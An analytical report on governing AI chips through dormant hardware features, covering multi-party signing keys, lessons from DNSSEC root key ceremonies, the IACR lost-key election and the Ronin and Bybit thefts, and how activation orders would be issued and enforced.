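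Imaging works better for checking keys in mask ROM than keys in fuses. Mask ROM has the same pattern in every chip made from the same masks, so imaging one chip reveals the keys in all of them. Fuses can differ from chip to chip, so signers would have to rely on attestation to check them. Caliptra's certificates cover the hashes of both parties' keys, whether the owner's hash is in the fuses, whether debugging is on, and the state of the fuse that disables rollback protection. But these certificates come from the chip being checked, so they are useful only if inspectors have good reason to think its reporting circuits are genuine.

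Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the checks on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers configure after manufacture. Its uniform structure might make alterations easier to spot, and auditors can examine the configuration publicly. Engineers can also load different configurations that do the same job, which makes it hard for a factory to plant a useful backdoor in advance. The configuration would need as much protection from unauthorised changes as the signing rule.

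### Processors from rival blocs

Signers who can't agree to trust any one manufacturer could use two. In a FlexHEG variant that Aarne and Petrie describe, two rival blocs each make their own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in an American processor, for example, could not activate metering on its own, because the Chinese processor would still treat metering as off.

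The arrangement prevents secret activation better than it prevents sabotage. Either bloc could build in a fault that made its processor disagree on command, which would lock the other bloc's chips. The pair of processors works like a two-of-two signing rule, in which either party alone can block. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and settling disagreements by a two-thirds vote. Sabotage would then require two manufacturers instead of one, but any two could also activate the feature together, and a world with two main blocs may not have a credible third manufacturer.

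Two processors also can't protect against a mistake in the specification they share. Two teams may also interpret a rare case differently in good faith, which could lock a data centre whose operator has done nothing wrong. Cost is a smaller concern. Aarne and Petrie think raising the overhead from, for example, 5% to 10% of a device's cost would not be fatal.

They also consider having each bloc build the protection for the other's chips, so that each has a reason to make it strong. They think this could work for the tamper-proof enclosure but not for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

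Both blocs would still have to trust the circuit that compares the two outputs, since anyone who controlled it could make it ignore one of the processors. Aarne and Petrie propose protecting it with nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. They leave the technical details of connecting the processors for later work.

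## Creating, storing and replacing the keys

Even a perfectly built chip will activate the feature for anyone who can produce enough valid signatures. Under a five-of-seven rule, a thief with five private keys can activate the feature, and if three signers lose their keys, it can no longer be activated. Measures against theft and loss often conflict. For example, keeping a second copy of a key in another city protects against losing it in a fire but gives thieves a second place to steal it from.

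### The internet's root key

The best working precedent is the root key-signing key of DNSSEC, the system that adds digital signatures to the Domain Name System (DNS). DNS translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The signatures let resolvers, the servers that look up names, detect forged answers. All these checks depend on one key pair, the root key-signing key. Resolvers around the world store its public key, much as AI chips would store their signers' public keys. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the private key, and the staff of its IANA service look after it.

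Hardware security modules (HSMs) in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, hold the private key. These tamper-resistant devices sign with a key without releasing it. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 cryptographic officers from 13 countries, seven for each site. Seven other volunteers hold recovery shares, which can unlock the backups, and 12 more people are in reserve. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), using the key takes three of a site's seven officers, and unlocking a backup takes five of the seven recovery shares. None of these people may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

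Staff normally use the key four times a year, in a scripted and witnessed procedure called a key ceremony. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Two staff members open two safes. One contains the HSMs, and the other contains the smart cards that activate them, in locked boxes.
2. At least three officers unlock their boxes with keys they have brought from home.
3. Three cards go into the HSM, one at a time.
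4. The administrator checks the hash of the file that needs a signature, and the HSM signs it.
5. Staff shut down the HSM and return everything to the safes.

According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, a witness records every departure from the script, an outside auditor attends, and members of the public may watch. Staff try to have at least four officers present in case one can't complete the task. IANA's policy publishes the cards' PIN (11223344), so protection comes from the safes, the boxes and the number of people in the room.

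The IANA ceremony is a good model of procedure but a weaker model of shared control, because one organisation runs both rooms, both are in the United States, and resolvers check only a single ordinary signature. Governments that distrust each other would each want an HSM on their own territory, and would want the chip to count their signatures. Each could still run an IANA-style ceremony at home. If five governments each required three of their own officers, an activation order would need at least 15 people.

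### Creating the keys

With separate signatures, each signer's HSM generates its own key pair. Staff export the public key, and observers from the other signers write down its hash so they can later compare it with what the factory put in the chips.

The signer should also prove that it has the matching private key by signing a fresh text that the observers choose. Otherwise it could, by mistake or on purpose, hand over a public key with no matching private key, and the chips would list a signer that can never sign. A five-of-seven rule would then become five of six without anyone noticing. IANA requires a similar proof when it publishes a new root key.

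Keys should be backed up before they are used. IANA doesn't let a key enter service until copies have safely reached every site. If a courier loses track of a package, IANA treats the key inside as compromised and never uses it. Backing up first makes even more sense for chips, because a fuse burned at the factory can't be reset. A government whose only HSM failed a week after production started would lose its vote on every chip already made, unless the signing rule let the others approve a replacement key.

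Distributed key generation, in which the signers jointly create shares of one private key, is riskier at this stage than having each government generate a separate key. A badly generated separate key endangers one vote, but a flaw in the joint protocol can expose the whole key. Experts have missed such flaws, including the one behind the attack on TALUS's key generation. According to a paper abstract from IACR (2024), one of the only references defining this kind of protocol for elections defines an insecure one. That reference was cited as the basis for the voting system Belenios, which turned out not to have the same weakness.

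### Storage and backup

IANA's HSMs must meet the highest level of the American security standard FIPS 140-2, which requires a device to detect physical intrusion and erase its keys, or level 3 of the newer FIPS 140-3. An HSM makes a key hard to copy, but anyone who has the device and enough cards can use it to sign any order, so a signer has to guard the room and the cards as well as the key.

There are two encrypted backups of the root key for each site. The key that decrypts them exists outside the HSMs only as seven shares on smart cards, one for each recovery share holder. A thief would therefore need a backup from a guarded safe and cards from five people in several countries. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* suggests that holders keep their cards in a safe deposit box at a local bank.

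*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys that sign operating licences would permanently disable the chips, because they could never get another licence. To prevent this, Petrie recommends several encrypted backups in different places, certified HSMs, and strong physical access controls wherever the keys are kept. The HSMs and access controls also guard against theft.

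Losing the keys that sign activation orders is less serious than losing licence keys, because a feature that is off stays off. This is a reason to use different keys for the two jobs. Licence keys may have to sign every day on connected servers and need plenty of backups, while activation keys can stay offline in a safe, with fewer copies.

HSMs also wear out, and manufacturers discontinue them. ICANN generated a new root key in 2023 and then abandoned it because the HSMs were reaching the end of their life, according to a timeline on the site of NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group. ICANN has explained that the change to new HSMs made another key necessary. The protections that stop a thief from extracting a key may also prevent its transfer to a successor from a different manufacturer. Signers should therefore test how they would move a key to another model before any chip depends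 on that key. They should also buy HSMs from different manufacturers, so that a discontinued product or hidden flaw doesn't affect all the signers.

### A lost key in the IACR election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a leading scholarly society for cryptographers, held its 2025 election on an online voting system called Helios. Votes were secret even from the organisers because the key to decrypt the result was split among three election committee members, who acted as trustees. The IACR required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome.

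When voting ended, one trustee could not help decrypt the result because he had lost his private key. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* identifies him as the cryptographer Moti Yung. The IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The encrypted votes were intact, but nobody could ever count them, so the society had to annul the election. DIGIT reports that the society decided to vote again, with a new trustee, clearer written procedures, and a rule that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result.

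The new rule is somewhat less protective against collusion but much more reliable. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing their key, an election that needs all three trustees fails about 6% of the time, while one that needs any two fails about 0.12% of the time.

The IACR could recover from its mistake easily because its members only had to vote again. Recovery could be impossible for chips already in data centres if activating their governance features required signatures from all three signers and one lost its key. Replacing that key would mean amending the signing rule, and if amendments also required all three signatures, the features could never be activated. The loss would then have the same effect as a signer's permanent refusal, except that negotiation could not end it.

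### Stolen keys in the Ronin theft

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis created for its online game Axie Infinity. Its "bridge" held cryptocurrency that users had moved from another blockchain, Ethereum. Nine computers called validators each had a private key, and any withdrawal needed five signatures. On 23 March 2022, attackers used valid signatures to withdraw 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of the dollar-linked coin USDC, together worth more than half a billion dollars, in two transactions.

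Ronin's *Back to Building* explains how the attackers got the keys. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. The attackers tricked one employee with targeted fake messages, then moved through the company's network until they controlled all four. The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation of the game's users. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and three months later the attackers used it to obtain the DAO's signature.

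Nobody noticed the theft for six days. Fortune (2022) reports that it was discovered only when a user couldn't withdraw money. The FBI later attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers based in North Korea.

A thief had to compromise five of nine validators, but one company's network gave access to all five. Signers of activation orders would need to check for similar connections, such as a shared IT contractor or a remote maintenance account. Temporary permission to sign for someone else is especially dangerous, and a scheme should either ban it or make it expire automatically.

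In answers that ChainCatcher reposted, Ronin's team said it had set the threshold as low as five of nine because some validators were lagging behind or stuck. Afterwards it planned to require eight of nine. That makes theft much harder, but two missing keys would then stop all withdrawals, where previously it took five. Adding independent validators, which Ronin also did, avoids some of this trade-off.

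The theft would have been harder to spot if the keys had controlled a dormant feature. People eventually notice missing money, but copying a key leaves the original in place, and a thief could wait years before using the copy.

### Separate keys for each batch of chips

Ronin's five-signature rule did not stop the thieves, so a scheme also needs to limit the damage from stolen keys. Petrie's separate keys for each batch of chips would do this. If a manufacturer sold five million chips in ten equal batches, a thief who stole enough keys for one batch could activate the feature on only 500,000 chips.

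Giving each batch its own keys works only if stealing one batch's keys doesn't make it easy to steal the others. With seven signers and ten batches, there are 70 private keys. If each signer keeps all ten of its keys in one HSM and activates them with the same cards, someone who gains control of that HSM can sign as that signer for every batch. Storing each key in its own device, with its own cards, would separate the keys but require 70 devices, not counting backups.

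A sensible compromise is to create a new set of keys for each year's chips. Each signer could move the older keys to a different vault, and new chips could use newer algorithms and HSMs. The yearly key ceremony would also give staff regular practice. The main drawbacks are that activating the governance features on all chips would require every signer to sign separately for each year's chips, and that losing one year's keys would make it permanently impossible to activate the features on that year's chips, even though the other chips could still be activated.

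### Why long dormancy makes this harder

Regular use reveals broken equipment and missing people. IANA normally uses the root key every three months and still gets surprises. On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff doing routine maintenance in El Segundo found a fault in one safe's mechanism. *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (IANA, 2020) announced a delay and mentioned the replica site in Virginia as a fallback. A locksmith then spent two full working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). That Saturday, Davies (2020) reported in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and the ceremony would start at about midnight UTC.

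The delay caused no interruption, because ceremonies take place weeks ahead of need. For example, IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the February 2025 ceremony produced signatures for the quarter beginning in April. Signers who opened their safes for the first time in eight years during an AI emergency would not have those spare weeks.

Losses also accumulate when nobody looks for them. Suppose each of seven signers has a 2% chance every year of losing its key without noticing. After ten years, the chance that a particular key has gone is

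1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%,

and the chance that at least three have gone, which makes a five-of-seven order impossible, is about 12%. If the signers tested their keys every year and immediately replaced any they had lost, three would have to disappear within the same year. The chance of that happening at some point in the ten years is only about 0.26%. The 2% is a guess, and the calculation assumes that losses are independent, but yearly tests help greatly under any similar assumptions.

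Knowledge also gets lost. The engineer who wrote the signing software may have retired, the computer that runs it may no longer start, and the instructions may refer to a ministry that no longer exists. Old permissions, like the one in the Ronin case, remain active because nobody remembers them.

### Rehearsals that activate nothing

IANA's procedures for its recovery share holders are a useful starting point, since their cards also sit unused for years. In *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, IANA asks them to provide evidence every year that the card is still safe in its sealed bag. Every five years they travel to a ceremony, where staff test or update the card. They must also be able to travel to an emergency ceremony, which IANA expects to hold 48 to 72 hours after announcing it.

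A sealed bag proves that a card exists, but the card inside could have failed years earlier. Signers of activation orders should do more, and four kinds of rehearsal would cover most of what can go wrong:

- **A yearly test signature.** Each signer uses its real key to sign a text that authorises nothing, and the others check the result.
- **A full activation of test chips.** The signers keep a few dozen chips with a special set of test keys. They sign a complete activation order with these keys and watch the chips obey it. Ordinary chips would reject the order because the keys are wrong.
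- **A recovery exercise.** Every few years, each signer restores a backup to a spare HSM, signs a test text and erases the spare.
- **A surprise call.** Without warning, the organisers see how many signers can have their officers in the room within 72 hours.

The test signature uses a key that can activate real chips, so signers should not sign a random-looking string without knowing what it is. A dishonest organiser could send them the hash of a genuine activation order and call it a test. Every message should therefore begin with a code for its type, and chips should ignore any message marked as a test. Each signer's own equipment should compute the hash from the full readable text, so that signers can see what they are signing. IANA similarly restricts the root key to signing the root zone's set of keys or a proof that IANA still has the private key.

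Rehearsals are risky because someone could copy, misuse or damage a key whenever it leaves the safe. Once a year seems about right for test signatures, and less often for recovery exercises, because they create a second working copy of the key. If a signer fails a test, the others should presume its key is lost and start replacing it while they still have enough signatures to do so. A successful test shows only that a signer is able to sign, and a government that passes every rehearsal could still refuse a real order.

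### Staff turnover and fresh shares

Only four of the people who took IANA's 21 officer and recovery seats in 2010 still hold them. IANA vets reserves in advance and asks those who retire to hand over their credentials at a final ceremony. A handover isn't always possible. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky, who held one of the seven recovery shares, died in 2021, and his successor took over the seat in 2022. Recovery needs only five shares, so the system could tolerate the gap. Governments should expect faster turnover than IANA has had, because officials often change posts every few years.

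With separate signatures, staff changes need not affect the chips. Each key belongs to the signer and stays in its HSM, so a departing officer takes no copy away, and the signer can cancel the officer's card and issue another. With a threshold signature, if a departing officer could have copied a share, the signers should refresh the shares by jointly creating shares of the number zero and adding them to the existing ones. This changes every share but not the private key or the public key in the chips.

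Refreshing the shares also protects against an attacker who steals them gradually. Under a five-of-seven rule, someone who stole two shares in 2029 and three more in 2033 could sign. If the signers had refreshed their shares in 2031, the two old shares would not combine with the three new ones. Brandão and Peralta ask teams submitting threshold schemes to NIST to discuss recovery from such "mobile" attacks, in which the attacker moves from one party to another over time.

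The method has two weaknesses. Holders must delete their old shares, as with any reissue, and a holder that misses a refresh cannot use its share until the others help restore it. A signer that neglected its duties for years could therefore become unable to sign even if it never lost its share.

Separate keys can't be refreshed in this way. A stolen key stays useful until the chips stop accepting it, so a thief could collect five of them over a decade. The main remedy is to replace the keys from time to time.

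### Replacing and retiring keys

On 11 October 2026 ICANN replaced the DNSSEC root key for only the second time. The first replacement came in 2018, a year later than planned, because data on resolvers' readiness were hard to interpret. ICANN aimed to change the key again in 2021, but the pandemic kept officers from travelling, and then it had to abandon the 2023 key. It generated the current key, KSK-2024, in 2024. Under IANA's policy, a key is expected to be in use for about five years, but the outgoing one had been signing for eight.

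ICANN published the new public key in the root zone in January 2025, 21 months before the key change. Resolvers that update automatically must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it. The wait gave everyone else time to update and, as IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* notes, provided a standby key for an emergency. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key.

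The change itself went well. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, reports that ICANN announced on 15 October that it had completed the change as planned and was evaluating reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found a few reports of problems in online forums. One administrator reported that mail was stuck because servers running older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains. An ASUS router owner found that its firmware contained only the old key.

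An AI chip with its signers' keys in permanent memory would have the same problem as the router. Even if a chip can accept new keys, its owner may prefer not to deliver them. Resolver operators have a strong reason to update because their users would otherwise lose service, but the owner of a chip with a dormant feature has no such reason unless the chip needs updates to keep running.

Some chips will therefore still have the old list of signers after others have received the new one. To update these chips, the signers need to sign the new list with their old private keys only once and archive the signed message. Anyone can deliver it years later to a chip from a warehouse, followed by any later amendments in order. The signers can destroy the old keys as soon as they have archived the message. Destroying them also stops a group of former signers from approving a rival list.

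IANA's rules for retiring keys are a good model. JPRS gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old root key. IANA's policy is to destroy a replaced key at each site's next ceremony once the key has been out of use for 30 days, and the policy forbids archiving the private key. Witnesses can watch a government wipe its registered HSMs and backups, but they can't prove that it never made another copy. This is one more reason to create keys in front of observers and list every copy from the start.

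ICANN's next change will be more ambitious because it involves a new algorithm. ICANN (2026) received 12 submissions on the plan, some with technical concerns, and decided to go ahead as proposed. Domain Brief reports that ICANN will generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and phase out the current RSA key in 2029. Resolvers can switch because they check signatures in software, whereas a chip needs circuits or replaceable code for the new algorithm.

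### Recovery keys as a second way in

Every method of recovering from lost keys gives somebody a way to act without the usual approvals. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), for example, allows staff to drill open the officers' boxes on camera and use the cards if the officers can't attend and signatures are about to expire. Drilling would also work outside such an emergency, though it would be very conspicuous, so the three-of-seven rule restrains ICANN only as long as ICANN follows its own procedures.

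In April 2020 the pandemic forced a milder version of this. Four representatives gave staff the keys to their boxes, and the staff acted for them at the 41st ceremony (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). According to The Register, the staff prepared nine months of signatures instead of three because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible. This was reasonable, and the officers agreed to it, but it left one organisation holding everything needed to use the key. Governments would be unlikely to accept that for an order that could restrict their computers.

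A chip could allow recovery in two main ways. One is a master recovery key that can replace the whole list of signers. The other is a standby key for each signer, stored in a different place from the signer's main key, which can take over only that signer's vote. To compare them, suppose that over ten years each key independently has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen. Under a five-of-seven rule, the chances are as follows.

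| Recovery method | Too many keys lost for anyone to activate | Thief can activate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 270 | 1 in 166,000 |
| A standby key for each signer | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 6,400 |
| One master recovery key | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 20 |

The master key is the worst choice, because a thief who has it doesn't need any of the other keys. Splitting it among several holders would help, but if three of five holders could use it, three people could do what was supposed to take five governments. A master key is safe only if using it is at least as hard as satisfying the ordinary rule, but then it helps little when signers are missing.

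Standby keys make loss thousands of times less likely and theft about 26 times more likely. With these numbers, the trade is worthwhile because loss is a much larger risk than theft without standby keys. The risk of theft is probably higher than the table shows, because a capable intelligence service would target all seven signers at once and might exploit the same weakness in each. A thief who stole a standby key could also lock out its rightful owner by replacing the main key first.

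How much recovery a scheme needs depends on what the keys control. For a metering feature that is useful but not essential, the signers could rely on ordinary backups and a five-of-seven rule, which still works if two keys are lost, and accept a small chance that the feature can never be activated. For operating licences, where losing the keys would permanently disable the chips, standby keys seem worth the added risk of compromise.

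## Issuing an activation order and getting chips to obey it

Suppose seven treaty members want to switch on usage metering in five million AI chips, and an activation order is valid if any five of them sign it. Even if their keys are safe and the chips contain the right signing rule, the members have to write the order, check the firmware it relies on, make sure they sign the text they intended, test the order on a few chips, and deliver it to data centres whose owners may not want it.

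### Writing the order

One member starts the process by circulating a draft order and its reasons for activating the feature. The reasons can run to many pages, but the order has to be a short file in a fixed format, since a chip can't interpret a phrase like "reasonable reporting intervals". After a code that distinguishes real orders from rehearsals, the file might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Misuse it prevents |
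|---|---|---|
| Feature | Usage metering | Someone uses approval for metering to switch on licensing |
| Settings | Monthly reports, totals only | An official later chooses daily reports |
| Firmware | Hash of release 12 | Someone substitutes a program that does more than count |
| Chips covered | Two named models | Someone applies the order to other chips |
| Sequence number | 7 | Someone brings back an order that the signers have replaced |
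| Start date | 1 March 2031 | Metering begins before owners have had notice |
| Expiry date | 1 March 2032 | Someone keeps an unused order and delivers it years later |

*A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (Moran et al., 2022) lists similar requirements for updates to small connected devices, including sequence numbers, device-type identifiers and expiry times. Operating licences need slightly different fields from activation orders. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) ties each licence to a single chip, because an owner could otherwise use one licence on thousands of chips. An activation order usually only needs to name the chip models, because the signers want every covered chip to obey it and copying it therefore does no harm.

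A chip stores the highest sequence number it has accepted and rejects any order whose number isn't higher. If order 7 activates metering and order 8 activates licensing, a chip that receives order 8 first will never accept order 7. To avoid this, either each order should set out the complete state of every feature, or each feature should have its own counter. Two conflicting orders could also carry the same number. Under a five-of-seven rule, at least three signers must have signed both, because 5 + 5 − 7 = 3. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signer's key in a device that records what it has signed and refuses to sign a conflicting message, but they leave the details to further research.

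An expiry date protects owners from a forgotten order, but it also lets an unwilling owner avoid the order by waiting. If an owner avoids the order in the table until March 2032, the signers would have to issue a new one, and by then they may no longer agree. The date also works only if the chip has a clock that its owner can't set back. The signers should specify whether the date ends the period for installing the order or the metering itself.

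### Rebuilding the firmware

The order contains the hash of a firmware release, and the signers need to know what that release does. The manufacturer can publish the source code, the human-readable version of the program. Each signer's engineers can then compile it with the manufacturer's tools and settings and compare the result's hash with the one in the order. This works only if the manufacturer has made the build reproducible, since even a date stamp inserted during compilation changes the hash.

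Matching hashes show that the published source produces the firmware, but not that the source is harmless, so somebody still has to read it. Petrie recommends auditors and security testers from outside the chip companies, which also want to keep costs low and avoid disrupting customers. The compiler is another weak point, because a doctored copy used by all seven teams could insert the same hidden function into every build.

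While the engineers do this, officials review the settings, the legal basis and the effect on their own country's data centres. If at least five governments are satisfied, their officers can open the safes and sign. The officers might still sign something other than the order the officials reviewed.

### How Bybit's signers approved a theft

On 21 February 2025, three executives of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what their screens showed as a routine transfer between two company accounts. Their approval instead gave control of one of the accounts to hackers, who took about $1.5 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to then.

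The account was a "cold wallet", meant for long-term storage. A program on the Ethereum blockchain released the account's money only with three valid signatures. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that there were six possible signers. The signers worked through a website run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software.

Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack* reports that the attack began on 4 February, when the hackers got a Safe developer to download a software project disguised as a stock-investment simulator. They stole temporary credentials for Safe's cloud account, which let them bypass its multi-factor login. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that they kept to the developer's working hours to avoid notice. On 19 February they altered a script on Safe's website. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that the script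 acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, probably the hackers' own, so Safe's other customers saw nothing unusual.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what happened when a Bybit signer clicked to sign:

1. The script saved a copy of the transfer on the screen.
2. It sent a different instruction to the signer's wallet for signature.
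3. After the signer approved, the script put the original transfer back, with the signature for the other instruction attached.
4. The website passed this package to the next signer, who also saw an ordinary transfer.

The hidden instruction looked like a transfer of zero tokens. It made the wallet run a small program the hackers had written, which overwrote the stored address of the wallet's controlling code. The hackers' code then controlled the wallet, so they needed no more signatures. They emptied it within 13 blockchain blocks, or less than three minutes, and put clean copies of the script back on the website. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, had approved the transfer from his home in Singapore. He learned of the theft half an hour later, when his finance chief phoned, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), reprinted from *The New York Times*. The FBI's *North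 Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor.

All three signatures were genuine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers had found no flaw in the wallet's contracts or source code. Requiring all six signatures wouldn't have helped if all six signers had relied on the same website.

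The signers could have noticed the change, because their wallets received the altered instruction. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an analyst at the blockchain firm Chainalysis said they had approved it without checking the full details on their hardware devices. But Rivas and colleagues show that the change was hard to spot. The two versions differed in long strings of digits and in a code that was 1 instead of 0, and Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with the same code a month earlier.

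### Showing signers what they are signing

The same trick could work on an activation order. Five officials might see "metering, monthly reports" on their screens while their signing devices received an order to replace the list of signers. If they signed, the chips would accept the order because they can check only whether it has five valid signatures.

Each signer needs a way to read the order that doesn't depend on the system that delivered it. An officer could carry the file to an offline computer, where software from the signer's own engineers translates every field into plain words and computes the hash. The officers would then compare hashes by telephone, and the signing device would show the hash once more before signing. They need to compare all 64 characters, because an attacker who only had to match the first eight could use a graphics card to try about four billion variations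 of a false order in seconds.

The extra display has to be on separate hardware. In 2024, hackers took over the laptops of several developers at Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender. The laptops showed the familiar Safe website while the developers' hardware devices signed away control of the company's wallet. The Block puts the loss at $50 million. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, neither inspecting the screens nor simulating the transactions revealed that the transactions had been swapped. The Wilson Center recommends simulation before signing, but signers should run it on a machine that the attackers are unlikely to control, using the exact file that the device will sign.

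Signers should also check each other's signatures. After the first Bybit executive signed, the package contained one transaction and a signature for a different one. Safe's server accepted the package without checking that the two matched, though Safe has since added that check. If the second executive had checked the first signature against the transaction on an independent computer, the mismatch would have shown up.

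A narrow order format limits what a deceived signer can authorize. Rivas and colleagues blame the Bybit theft partly on a wallet that could run almost any instruction, when the company needed only simple transfers. An activation order should contain feature codes and numbers but no program, and the chip should reject anything else. Changes to the list of signers should use a separate message type with its own warning on the display.

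The last safeguard is a delay. The Wilson Center argues that a waiting period for large withdrawals would have given Bybit time to review the transaction and freeze the funds. If an activation order takes effect two weeks after signing, outsiders have time to read the published text, and the signers can still cancel a bad order with a higher-numbered one.

### Publication, trial and proof

The signers publish the order with its signatures, the firmware and the source code. Dalrymple wants owners to be able to trust that chips restrict computing only under disclosed policies, with no secret way to shut a company down. A chip can't check for itself whether an order has been published. It could require a signed receipt from a public register, but the register's operator could then block orders.

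The first order should cover only a trial batch, for example 500 chips of different ages doing different kinds of work. If a fault stops one chip in 200, the chance that the trial reveals it is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

Without a trial, the same fault would stop about 25,000 of the five million chips. A trial requires the officers to sign again for the general order, but they could avoid this with a single order that takes effect on the trial chips a month before the rest. If the trial went badly, the signers would issue a cancellation, which owners would be glad to install.

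Owners can download the general order or carry it in on a drive. For isolated sites, Petrie and Aarne suggest bringing in licences through a data diode, a link that physically lets data flow only inward. The chip checks the order's signatures and fields, and must then act on the same copy it checked. Otherwise, an attacker could change the file between the check and its use, which is one of the threats Moran and colleagues list.

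To confirm that metering is on, an inspector sends each chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, the chip's identity, the firmware hash, the sequence number of the order and the current settings. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report. The report should also include the chip's minimum firmware version, to rule out a later return to the old firmware. A site with a one-way link can receive the order but can't send reports back, so someone has to physically carry the reports out of the site.

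### When owners decline to install it

A valid order has no effect on a chip that never receives it. In the simplest arrangement that Petrie and Aarne describe, the signers publish updates and owners choose whether and when to install them. This is enough for an owner who wants to prove something, such as a developer who has promised to stay under a computing limit. The developer will install the metering because otherwise the chips' reports would show that they were still running the old rules. But voluntary installation doesn't work when the signers need everyone to comply. Owners will accept the updates that benefit them and ignore the rest, so in practice the rules can only become looser, as Aarne and Petrie note.

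Governments could demand proof that the update had been installed and threaten to retaliate against anyone who failed to provide it. Aarne and Petrie think this could work in some cases, but a state could delay until its rivals had installed the update. It would then be the only one able to break the new rules until it installed the update itself.

Operating licences that specify a minimum firmware version put more pressure on owners to update. If the order depends on release 12, a chip still on release 11 can't use the next licences and stops when its old one runs out. The licence should also specify a minimum order number, because a chip might already have release 12 without having received the order that activates metering. Keeping a chip offline doesn't avoid these requirements, because an offline chip needs licences too.

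An existing licence remains valid until it expires, so its length sets the longest delay. Suppose licences last three months and an owner renews one on 28 February, the day before the signers start requiring the new order. The chip can run without metering until 28 May. If *L* is the length of a licence and the owner has *s* unused licences in reserve, the longest delay is

*D* = *L* × (1 + *s*).

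| Licence length | Longest delay | With one licence in reserve | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 12 |
| 1 week | 1 week | 2 weeks | 52 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 52,560 |

If renewal dates are spread evenly and nobody has stockpiled licences, the average delay is half the maximum. Petrie suggests that regulators prevent stockpiling by asking for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. A fixed calendar expiry date on each licence would also work.

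Licences that count clock cycles have no fixed end date. The example in Petrie's paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which an H100 running continuously would use in about six days. But an operator could secretly leave chips idle to save cycles for later, a risk that Petrie and Aarne would reduce by requiring usage reports.

If the firmware expires every three months, the chips need no separate licences. Aarne and Petrie would shorten the period to perhaps one month for early releases, when engineers are most likely to find bugs that need quick fixes. If the signers failed to agree on the next release, some of them could extend the current one's expiry date. But if one signature is enough for an extension, a government could publicly approve the new release while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres, and report the chips there as lost.

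### Chips sold without a licence requirement

If a chip has every governance feature switched off and no licence to renew, the signers have no technical way to make its owner install an order. The owner can withhold the order indefinitely, and the chip will keep working.

They would have to rely on law and commercial pressure. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests legislation that requires the update. Failing that, the US government could make the update a condition of keeping a "presumption of approval" for future chip purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Aarne and Petrie add that updated chips could be designed not to share advanced AI models with chips that can't prove they run newer firmware. These measures could work well on a large cloud company, which has a legal address and wants to buy more chips, but they would do little against a smuggler or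 a government with a secret data centre.

Even if owners install a licence requirement later, it may not be secure. Petrie estimates that a firmware version for existing chips would take about three months to demonstrate and six months to make more robust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that such licences are very unlikely to be secure against states, though security cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might help where inspectors have physical access.

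Designers who want orders to be enforceable therefore need to include a working licence requirement from the day of sale, even if metering and everything else stays off. Buyers would then depend on the signers even if licences were free until activation, and avoiding that dependence was much of the reason for making the feature dormant. A one-year licence might be a tolerable compromise for metering, since owners would install one file a year and could resist an order for at most a year. That delay is far too long for a feature meant to stop a dangerous training run.

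### Emergencies

Dalrymple's ten-minute policy updates could reach chips by broadcast, even through a data diode. Existing technology can send a small signed file that quickly, but governments act much more slowly.

There seems to be no published estimate of how long several governments would take to review and sign an activation order. IANA allows 48 to 72 hours just to assemble people for an emergency ceremony, and they don't have to negotiate. Suppose the seven governments take 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 14 and 30 days to decide. A five-of-seven order is ready when the fifth-fastest government signs, on day eight. By then, 1,152 ten-minute updates could have gone out.

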